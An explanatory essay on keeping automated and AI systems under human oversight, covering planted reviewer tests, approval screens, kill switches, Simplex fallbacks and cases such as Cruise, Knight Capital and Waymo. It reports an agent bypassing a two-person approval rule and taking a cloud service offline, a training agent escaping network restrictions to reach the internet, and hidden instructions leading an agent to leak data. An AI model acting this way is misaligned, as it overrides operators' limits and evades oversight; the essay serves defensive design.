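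Regular manual practice preserves skill over months and can take place away from the live system. *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026) uses aviation as its model. Modern turbine engines shut down in flight less than once per 100,000 hours, so a pilot may never experience an engine failure outside a simulator. US airline captains must still complete training or a proficiency check every six months, with scenarios such as an engine failure during take-off.

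Practice doesn't guarantee the right response. On TransAsia Airways flight 235, one of the two engines lost thrust shortly after take-off, and the crew misidentified the problem. The aircraft could have flown on the other engine, but it crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. Exercises therefore need to include diagnosis as well as rehearsed actions. People who supervise AI agents need to practise finding faults in unfamiliar work without the agent's help. Employers can also record the results to see whether supervisors' unaided performance is falling.

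### Planted failures

A planted failure is a known error that an employer inserts to see whether the supervisor catches it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a supervisor who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Planted failures can also make checking more worthwhile, because they give the supervisor something to find.

Planted failures work well as a measurement, as Anthropic's test of its reviewers illustrates. The evidence that they keep people alert is weaker. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between, and only six people contributed to the second figure. If the pattern is real, an occasional planted failure improves checking only briefly.

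An employer can also learn little about one person from a few planted failures. A supervisor who catches 80% of errors has about an 11% chance of catching ten out of ten (0.8¹⁰). To show with 95% confidence that someone catches at least 90%, an employer would need 29 catches in a row. Pooling the results of a whole team is more practical.

Planted errors must not cause harm. Anthropic changed only the text that testers saw, so the altered command never ran, even if a tester approved it. The errors must also resemble real silent faults, or supervisors will learn to recognise the planted ones. Someone might dismiss a real failure as a test, so supervisors should respond to every failure as real until the person running the test says otherwise.

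### Monitoring attention and rotating people

Cars monitor attention with cameras that follow the driver's eyes. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded gaze, heart and breathing data from people reviewing code, but none of these reliably separated the defects that participants fixed from those they missed. Time on task separated them better, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But some of the extra time will have gone on repairing the defect after finding it.

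Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer when the work is more complex. These records take little effort to collect, but they are a form of workplace surveillance, and employees will adapt to them. For example, a reviewer can leave the window open to make a review look longer. It is therefore safer to use the records to decide when to offer a break or plant a failure than to judge someone's performance.

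Rotation and enforced breaks deal with fatigue directly. Attention fell during the sessions of Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, and refusals fell in Anthropic's, but neither experiment tested whether a break restored them. Rotation also takes extra staff time, because the incoming supervisor has to learn what is happening. If supervisors change every two hours and overlap for 15 minutes, staff hours rise by 12.5%. Without the overlap, each new supervisor takes charge before learning what is happening.

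### Approvals that show consequences

A good display shows what the system is doing, what it is relying on and when it is near its limits. The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty showed the first two in letters too small to notice. A typical approval request from an AI agent shows even less, because it describes only the next step.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule.

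Their alternative shows the user's original restriction, the exact action, and the combined effect of the earlier steps, which here is that the file contains raw invoice rows. Each statement links to the recorded events behind it. The researchers tested four versions on 80 volunteers, who each judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
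|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts at all. The benefit of organising them by consequence is uncertain: the adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the two versions did equally badly, with seven unsafe approvals out of 30 each.

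The extra information also slows reviewers and leads them to refuse more legitimate requests, which matters more when unsafe requests are rare. If ten requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, the consequence view would prevent about three more unsafe approvals than the short description. Reviewers would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and take nearly five more hours. That is worthwhile for payments, deletions and confidential data, but not for every file an agent opens. The view also depends on the software that traces the earlier steps. That software caught 107 of 120 violations in a separate test, so reviewers can still show automation bias by relying on a wrong summary.

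### Deciding when to take control back

A supervisor must also decide when to stop approving steps and take over the work. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) base this decision on the agent's recent incidents. An agent that misreads its situation may act on the mistake and produce further errors, so each incident temporarily raises the expected rate of new ones. In two sets of recorded agent runs, models that included earlier incidents predicted later ones better than models that did not. The evidence is limited because the coding sessions used for testing contained only 52 incidents.

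A simplified example shows how the decision works. Suppose an agent working alone causes 0.1 incidents an hour. Each incident adds 0.4 an hour to that rate, and the addition halves every hour. An incident costs $300. Putting a person in control halves the rate but costs an extra $60 an hour. The hourly saving from human control is:

saving = ½ × incident rate × $300

This saving exceeds $60 whenever the rate is above 0.4 incidents an hour. With no recent incidents the saving is $15, so the agent should continue alone. One incident raises the rate to 0.5, and human control then saves more than it costs for about 25 minutes, a net gain of about $3. Two incidents in quick succession raise the rate to 0.9, and human control saves more than it costs for about 85 minutes, a net gain of about $45. If handing control over and back costs $20, the person should leave the agent alone after one incident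 and step in after two. The example leaves out the further incidents that a prevented one would have caused, so it understates the case for stepping in.

Yan and colleagues use a much fuller simulation, but its results still depend heavily on cost. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its standard value cut the share of time under human control from 76% to 14% in runs that began with the agent in charge. They also assume that the supervisor sees every incident promptly. A run of silent faults would look like a quiet period, and following the model would mean leaving the agent alone just when it needed attention. The model also doesn't cover the immediate stop needed when a single incident could cause severe harm.

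### AI agents as first responders to software outages

Companies that run online services keep engineers on call, taking turns to respond to alarms at any hour. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that AI agents should respond first. Engineers set alarm thresholds high to avoid waking people too often. An agent can cheaply investigate thousands of weak signals, close the false alarms, and propose fixes for the real ones. It would call a person only for problems new to it, with the evidence already assembled. Tane is building a product for this purpose. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports that the company already uses its own model in a similar role for failures in building and testing software.

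Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to handle many incidents well but doubts that they will always call a person in time. Agents need permission to change the live system in order to repair it. If they meet a problem they can't solve, they may try several repairs and make it worse. The engineers who join later must then understand the original fault and everything the agents have done since, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

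This worry has some precedent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which Amazon's Kiro agent was supposed to fix a bug. The agent had inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Google's *AI in SRE* also lists automated responses that make a problem worse among the risks its reliability engineers have to prevent.

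Kalache is more concerned about the engineers. They learn how their systems behave by handling routine incidents, and agents will take over most of those. He predicts that the average time to resolve an incident will fall, but that complex incidents will take much longer. He recommends regular simulated outages, and his employer has helped build a simulator for them.

Nobody in this debate offers data on how long hard incidents take after agents become first responders, and the usual measure, the average across all incidents, could hide an increase. Suppose a company has 95 routine incidents a month that take an hour each and five hard ones that take four hours each. The average is 1.15 hours. If agents cut the routine incidents to six minutes but the hard ones start taking eight hours, the average falls to about half an hour even though hard incidents last twice as long. Companies should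 therefore report hard incidents separately.

The main disagreement is over whether an agent can recognise a problem that it can't solve. Tane proposes a trial in which an agent investigates a team's noisiest alarm for two weeks and engineers count how often they reach a conclusion that the agent did not. This is a sensible test of routine work, but it gives almost no evidence about how the agent would handle new problems. His plan also ends with an engineer answering yes or no to a proposed fix, and people tend to approve such proposals without enough scrutiny.

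A cautious design would let agents investigate freely but limit how many repairs they may attempt before calling someone. Claude Code has a similar limit. After its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval. The design would also log every change and give engineers one control that stops all the agents. Engineers could handle some routine incidents themselves for practice.

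### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require many designers to address these problems. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* covers high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

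- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

These abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", in the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

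None of this applies yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

The clause on automation bias is the weakest part, because telling people about the bias has not prevented it in experiments. A company could satisfy the wording by adding a slide to its training. Mitchell and colleagues similarly object that such rules list what supervisors must be able to do but do not address whether they realistically can. An assessor should therefore ask what share of planted failures supervisors caught during ordinary shifts, and how long they had been working when they missed the others.

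## Falling back to a safe state without human help

Some faults leave even an attentive person no time to respond. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, could only shout over the radio. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the dive's average speed, the aircraft would have fallen 3,000 feet in about three seconds.

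The automatic system was a fallback: it acts when the main controller cannot. Here the main controller was the pilot, but the same design works when the main controller is software.

### Choosing a safe state

When no person can act in time, a system can stop, continue with reduced function, hand control to a simpler controller, or undo its recent actions. The best choice depends mainly on whether the system is safe once it stops.

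| System | Usual fallback | When it may be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Slow down and stop, out of traffic if possible | In a tunnel, on a railway crossing, or with someone under the car |
| Aircraft | Keep flying with simpler controls and land | When the fault also affects the data those controls need |
| Spacecraft | Turn the solar panels to the Sun, switch off what it can spare, and wait for instructions | During a landing or an engine firing that cannot wait |
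| Software agent | Pause, then undo recent actions | Halfway through a set of linked changes, or after an action nobody can reverse |

An aircraft in flight cannot pull over and stop as a car can. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, note that the safety case for aircraft automation currently relies on handing control to a pilot. If airlines reduce the crew, the automation will have to handle more hazards itself. One way to do this is to keep flying with damaged parts. Frost, Goebel and Celaya, in *A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications*, describe software that estimates how long a worn component will last and adjusts the flight accordingly, which might mean putting less load on a failing actuator and choosing a closer airport.

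A spacecraft can usually wait for help from Earth, but not while landing. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, so nobody on Earth could have corrected Schiaparelli's altitude estimate during its six-minute descent.

A safe state also has to last until help arrives. A car can stand in a traffic lane with its hazard lights on for a few minutes at modest risk, but standing there for an hour is much riskier. A hovering drone is safe only until its battery runs down. The designer has to specify how long the system can hold each safe state and who will bring it out of that state.

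### How the Simplex architecture works

The simpler controller needs to take over before the situation is beyond saving. The Simplex architecture is a standard way to arrange this. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It has an advanced controller, which performs well but is too complex to verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. The decision module repeats these steps many times a second:

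1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts where that action would leave the system.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the system safe from there, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over at once.
5. The advanced controller gets control back only when the system is well clear of danger.

The third step depends on the idea of a recoverable state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as those from which the simple controller can keep the system within its safety limits from then on. A state can be within the limits without being recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 mph. It will hit the wall in about 14 milliseconds, whatever its controller does. A decision module that switched only after the system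 broke a safety limit would therefore always switch too late.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller needs only to maintain or recover safety, so one that can only brake may be enough for a car. Engineers can also replace the advanced controller without repeating the proof, because the proof doesn't rely on it. This makes Simplex attractive for learned models, which developers update often and can rarely verify.

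### The switching rule for braking

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its simple controller can only brake. The brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow the car at 6 m/s². The distance it needs is:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

= 15 × 0.5 + 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres

The simple controller must therefore take over at least 26.25 metres before the obstacle. At 26 metres the car has not broken any rule, but a collision is already unavoidable.

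The decision module also needs a margin, because it checks only at intervals and its measurements are imperfect. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture* describes a common method of basing the margin on the fastest the state can change between two checks. If the module checks every 0.1 seconds and the advanced controller could be accelerating the car at 3 m/s², the car may cover another 1.5 metres and reach 15.3 m/s before the next check. It would then need about 27.2 metres to stop. Adding a metre for error in the measured distance brings the total to about 29.7 metres, so the module should switch at about 30 metres.

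The guarantee holds only if these assumptions are true. On a wet road where the car can slow at only 3 m/s², it needs 45 metres to stop. If it switched at 30 metres, it would hit the obstacle at about 9.5 m/s, or 34 km/h. The designer can always assume the worst road, which makes the car brake early in dry weather, or estimate the grip and accept that the estimate may be wrong.

The same formula can set the speed for reduced operation. If a dirty sensor can detect obstacles reliably only up to 15 metres away, the car can go no faster than 10.7 m/s (about 39 km/h) and still stop within that distance, with no safety margin. A car that loses a long-range sensor may therefore be able to slow down and drive to a safer place instead of stopping in the road, provided its software has an accurate estimate of how far it can still detect obstacles.

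Recoverable states are harder to work out in real systems, which have many more variables than speed and distance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares the options. Engineers can work out switching conditions in advance, which take little computation to check but may take control away unnecessarily. They can also have the computer do the proof while the system is running, which takes more processing. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), checks during operation replace the advance proof of the backup controller, so engineers can use a neural network even as the backup. The check must finish in time, and the system needs a stored plan that it has already found to be safe in case the check doesn't.

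All these versions work only while the decision module and the simple controller are running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) observes that a fault in the operating system can crash either of them and remove the guarantee. If they share a computer and a power supply with the advanced controller, one failure can disable all three. An assessor should ask what the simple controller shares with the system it is meant to replace.

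### How a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian

A fallback can work as programmed and still injure someone. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at around 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

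Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and its January 2024 report included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had lost track of where the woman was. One of the car's cameras captured her feet and lower legs, and the software briefly detected them under the car but did not recognise them as a person's. Its programmed response to a side impact was to leave the traffic lane.

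After hitting something that might be a person, an autonomous car should stay still until there is positive evidence that nobody is under or beside it. Pulling over is often right, since a car stopped in a lane is a hazard to others. But just after a collision, when Cruise's software had to decide whether to pull over, its information about its surroundings was least reliable. Moving unnecessarily is also a much worse mistake than unnecessarily blocking a lane until someone arrives, because it can kill a person under the car.

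Under that rule, a car will stop even after a knock from a shopping trolley, holding up traffic and perhaps an ambulance, and the problem grows when many cars stop at once. Cruise accepted some of this disruption in November 2023, when it recalled 950 cars through NHTSA and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after a similar collision. Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, so ordinary test driving would be unlikely to reveal the fault.

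California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In its order, the department said that Cruise had shown officials footage that ended at the first stop, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had tried to play the full video, but that connection problems may have kept officials from seeing all of it. It also concluded that Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for crash reports that omitted the dragging. Anyone judging a fallback needs the record of what the system did after it first stopped, and should not have to rely on the operator to volunteer it.

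### How Knight Capital traded without a limit

Unlike Cruise, whose fallback acted wrongly, the American stockbroker Knight Capital had no fallback on the part of its system that failed. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router flooded the stock market with unwanted orders for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out the causes.

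The router took customers' orders, called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders, which it sent to exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code in place. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting code to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.

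In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, reusing the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

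From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent 97 e-mails to a group of staff, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had almost an hour and a half to find the mistake before trading opened at 9:30. But Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

The eighth server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. Another part of its system had detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not send that information to the router. Nothing compared the number of orders leaving the router with the number entering it.

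Senior staff at Knight saw the positions building up as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits, gave no automatic alerts, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account holding these positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. If the $6.65 billion of positions built up evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, and the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. At that rate, an automatic stop at $100 million would have acted after about 41 seconds and, if the loss scaled with the positions, cut it to around $7 million. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of the strategies used by one of its trading groups.

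Because nothing had stopped the router, staff tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Undoing a recent change is often sensible, but the older version was unsafe with the orders now arriving. Stopping the router first would have given staff time to discover this.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. A stop would have limited how many unwanted shares Knight held, but it would not have made Knight completely safe, since the prices of those shares could still have moved.

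### Limits and undo for AI agents

An AI agent that makes purchases or changes files can repeat a mistake as fast as Knight's router, and each step may look acceptable by itself. The designer should therefore limit the total, the rate, and the number of consecutive failed attempts, as well as each single action. If the only limit is that purchases over $100 need approval, an agent can spend $50,000 in 500 purchases. If the agent can start copies of itself, all of them should share one allowance.

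The limit should be in the payment service or the database, where the agent cannot change it. An instruction to the agent not to overspend is no substitute, because the fault may lie in how it interprets instructions. The limit also has to use current figures:

worst-case spending = limit + spending rate × delay before the stop takes effect

Suppose an agent with a $1,000 limit rents computers costing $20 a minute, and the provider reports charges an hour late. The agent can spend $2,200 before the limit stops it. Any limit that relied on Knight's lagging screen would have had the same problem.

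Stopping an agent doesn't repair what it has already done, so designers should make its actions reversible where they can. Software can keep the previous version of every edited file, move deleted items to a holding area for 30 days, and delay outgoing e-mails for ten minutes. Some actions can't be fully undone. A refund for a mistaken purchase doesn't recover the time it took, and nobody can recall confidential data once an outsider has read it. The agent should leave such actions until last, after the rest of the task has been checked.

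Undoing an agent's changes also requires a record of the order in which it made them. If an agent transfers stock from one warehouse to another, reversing only the addition to the second leaves the goods recorded in neither. Databases prevent this by grouping linked changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. Actions spread over several companies' services usually have no such protection, so designers have to write and test a compensating action for each step.

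Backups protect against an agent only if the agent cannot delete or overwrite them. An agent that inherits an engineer's access rights, as Amazon's Kiro did, may well have access to them. A safer design keeps copies under a separate account that the agent has no credentials for, and blocks everyone from deleting them for a fixed period. That period must be longer than the time a silent fault is likely to go unnoticed. If a company keeps seven daily backups and an agent corrupts records for eight days before anyone notices, every copy may contain corrupted records.

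### Central halts

A company running thousands of agents also needs a way to stop them all. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, describes a September 2026 incident at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. An agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. About 12 minutes after the first question got through, an alert went off, and within another three minutes an employee had confirmed seeing it. An automatic stop should have ended the training run but failed, so employees had to end it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

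*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published a month earlier, states that teams should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. If the September alert had that priority, the stop came about two hours late.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that it can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. *Control Room* describes the system that does this, which connects all the research jobs that run OpenAI's models. OpenAI's engineers designed the system to survive failures elsewhere in the infrastructure, and if it fails itself, the models' output stops too. This is a good choice for research, where an unnecessary stop wastes time and money, but it would be a poor one for an agent that hospital staff depend on.

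The 35-second halt starts only when someone gives the order. With the same 12 minutes before the alert and the full 30 minutes to assess it, the agent would have been online for about 43 minutes, and the halt would account for little more than 1% of that. Ordering the halt automatically would therefore help much more than making it faster. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that OpenAI now stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. The September run was also supposed to stop automatically, so it will be important to see how often OpenAI tests the new mechanism and whether it works in those tests.

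Even a quick halt to a model's output does not necessarily stop a program that the agent has already started, and it cannot recall a message the agent has sent. Stan, citing Bloomberg, adds that large models run in data centres around the world that are designed to keep going when parts fail, and that the developer may not control all of them. Politicians in the United States have still proposed compulsory "kill switches". In September, California's governor ordered officials to pursue one for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. The regular checks may matter more than the switch, given that OpenAI's automatic stop failed when it was needed.

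### Whether to remove the human fallback

Because people are slow to take over and often miss failures, a designer might leave them out of the emergency response. The case for this is strong when faults are fast. Nobody could have saved the F-16 by radio, and a person watching Knight's screen could not have acted within a second. Removing the person also stops designers from relying on human control that doesn't exist. Uber would have found it harder to justify switching off the Volvo's emergency braking if it had had no operator to rely on in the Tempe car.

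The main objection to a simple fallback controller is that it may depend on the same detection as the system it replaces. A verified braking controller will not brake if the detection software never reports an obstacle. The proof covers how the controller responds to its inputs, not whether they are accurate. Schiaparelli's software followed its rule for shutting off the thrusters, but it used the wrong altitude. Cruise's fallback failed for a similar reason.

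Suppose an advanced driving system makes 100 dangerous errors, ten of them because it failed to detect an obstacle. The simple controller uses the same detection, so it misses those ten too. If it handles 99% of the other 90 correctly, about 11 errors remain unhandled. Making the simple controller perfect would reduce this only to ten, but giving it a separate sensor that finds nine of the ten missed obstacles would reduce it to about two.

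A supervisor might also catch some of the 11. If people caught a third of them, as they did in the gauge-watching experiment with constant automation, about seven would remain. This improvement is much smaller than the one from the separate sensor, and it assumes that the supervisor has time to act. However, the separate sensor would add some false alarms.

People remain useful for faults that nobody planned for. A simple controller can handle only the hazards its designers anticipated, whereas the Lion Air crew with a third pilot worked out a response to a problem that was not in their manuals. It is better for an automatic fallback with its own means of detection to handle the first seconds, and for a person to decide what happens next. At Cruise, that would have meant keeping the car still until someone had looked underneath it.

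## When many systems fail or ask for help at once

If a car must stay still until a person has checked it, someone must be free to check. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis had to drive where traffic lights were out. The cars requested help faster than Waymo's staff could answer, and some blocked streets while they waited.

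### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and had not yet adapted them to a large fleet.

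Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Traffic signals began to go dark at about noon, and for the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 pm, Waymo started recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, the requests rose far above their usual volume and the answers slowed down. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

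Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, a stop of at least two minutes where the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says some were ordinary traffic delays. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

That percentage is a poor measure of the disruption, because a three-minute stop counts the same as a 50-minute one. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's emergency services, lists 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In some of the worst cases, one stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another blocked a fire crew on the way to a burning building. Dispatchers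 called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city was receiving about 40% more emergency calls than usual, so its dispatchers had little time to spare.

These records are incomplete because city staff put emergency work first, and the agency accepts that it cannot fully separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout. The counts also conflict. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four. In its account of a March 2026 city hearing, SFCTA, the county transportation authority, gives at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to be the number of stops rather than cars.

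Philip Koopman, who had earlier warned about safety cases that rely on an absent driver, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. He said Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began having problems. The timing supports him. Firefighters who reached the substation at 2:20 pm had already found a Waymo in their way, more than three and a half hours before the suspension. The city received most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension, probably in part because cars still had to get through dark junctions to park or return to a depot. But the software also contributed, because its rule for requesting confirmation produced more requests than the staff could handle.

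Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its rulemaking. That claim is hard to accept after an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. At the March hearing, the company apologised for the disruption.

### How a backlog grows

Waiting for confirmation is a sensible fallback for a single car, because someone usually answers promptly and a short wait at a junction is safer than a wrong guess. It also works for a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times. If each of 800 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others, about eight need it at any moment, and the number almost never exceeds 20. In a blackout, the cars' needs are no longer independent because many cars are affected at once, just as ice can affect several identical sensors together.

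The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 800 cars each make four requests an hour, and that 20 remote staff take a minute over each request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. The backlog then grows by:

800 × 4 − 1,200 = 2,000 requests an hour

After 30 minutes, 1,000 requests are waiting. At 1,200 an hour, a new request waits about 50 minutes for an answer.

This calculation assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. If every car stays put until it gets an answer, the backlog is smaller, because a waiting car doesn't reach another junction and make another request. In that case, about 430 cars are waiting after half an hour, and a new request takes about 22 minutes to be answered. The queue stops growing when 500 cars are stopped in the street and 300 are still moving, because those 300 make 1,200 requests an hour, which is as many as the staff can answer.

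In this example, a lasting queue forms only when each car makes more than 1.5 requests an hour. A company could run the fleet for months at one request per car an hour, see prompt answers every day, and have no warning of the queue that would form at four.

The table compares three remedies, using the version of the calculation in which cars wait for their answers.

| Change to the example | Cars waiting once the queue settles | Wait for an answer |
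|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 25 minutes |
| Halve the requests per car | 200 | 10 minutes |
| Double the staff | 200 | 5 minutes |
| Halve the fleet | 100 | 5 minutes |
| Halve the requests and double the staff | No lasting queue | Almost none |

No single change on this scale removes the queue, but two together can.

### Designing the fallback for a whole fleet

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with fewer confirmations. One decision by a person then replaces hundreds of answers. However, some of those confirmations may have been useful. To judge this, an assessor would need to know how often remote staff had told a car not to proceed. If they almost never did, the checks added delay but little safety.

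Waymo has also set up an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, which should help it suspend service earlier. The company should set the threshold for suspension in advance, so that nobody has to argue for stopping a profitable service during an emergency. It also has to decide where the cars will go. If they all drive home through dark junctions, they will generate more requests, so it may be better for many of them to park legally nearby and return in small groups.

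Extra staff are the most obvious remedy and probably the most expensive. Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars at the hearing, but Waymo (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that about half of the agents are in the Philippines and that they advise the cars without controlling them directly. If 800 cars in one city requested help at the same moment and each request took a minute, all 70 agents would need more than 11 minutes to respond, with nobody left for any other city. One agent for every 43 cars may be ample on a normal day, but handling a blackout depends on how many more trained people the company can bring in, and how quickly.

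First responders need a separate line with its own staff. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the first responders' hotline, so the people trying to clear the blocked streets had to wait. According to SFMTA, dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline during an earlier city emergency on 8 June 2025, when they spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

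The order in which staff answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith notes that pictures of the blackout show some robotaxis blocking others. He suggests that companies may lack good ways to rank and assign requests, and that a jam is hard to clear if the system treats each car as independent. An answer is wasted if the car that receives it is stuck behind another waiting car. In the invented example, if a quarter of the answers went to cars that couldn't move and had to ask again, the staff would resolve only 900 requests an hour, and the number of stopped cars would settle at 575 instead of 500. A fleet-level system would first free the car at the front of a jam, or the one blocking a fire station. Waymo said at the hearing that it had since created a form of triage.

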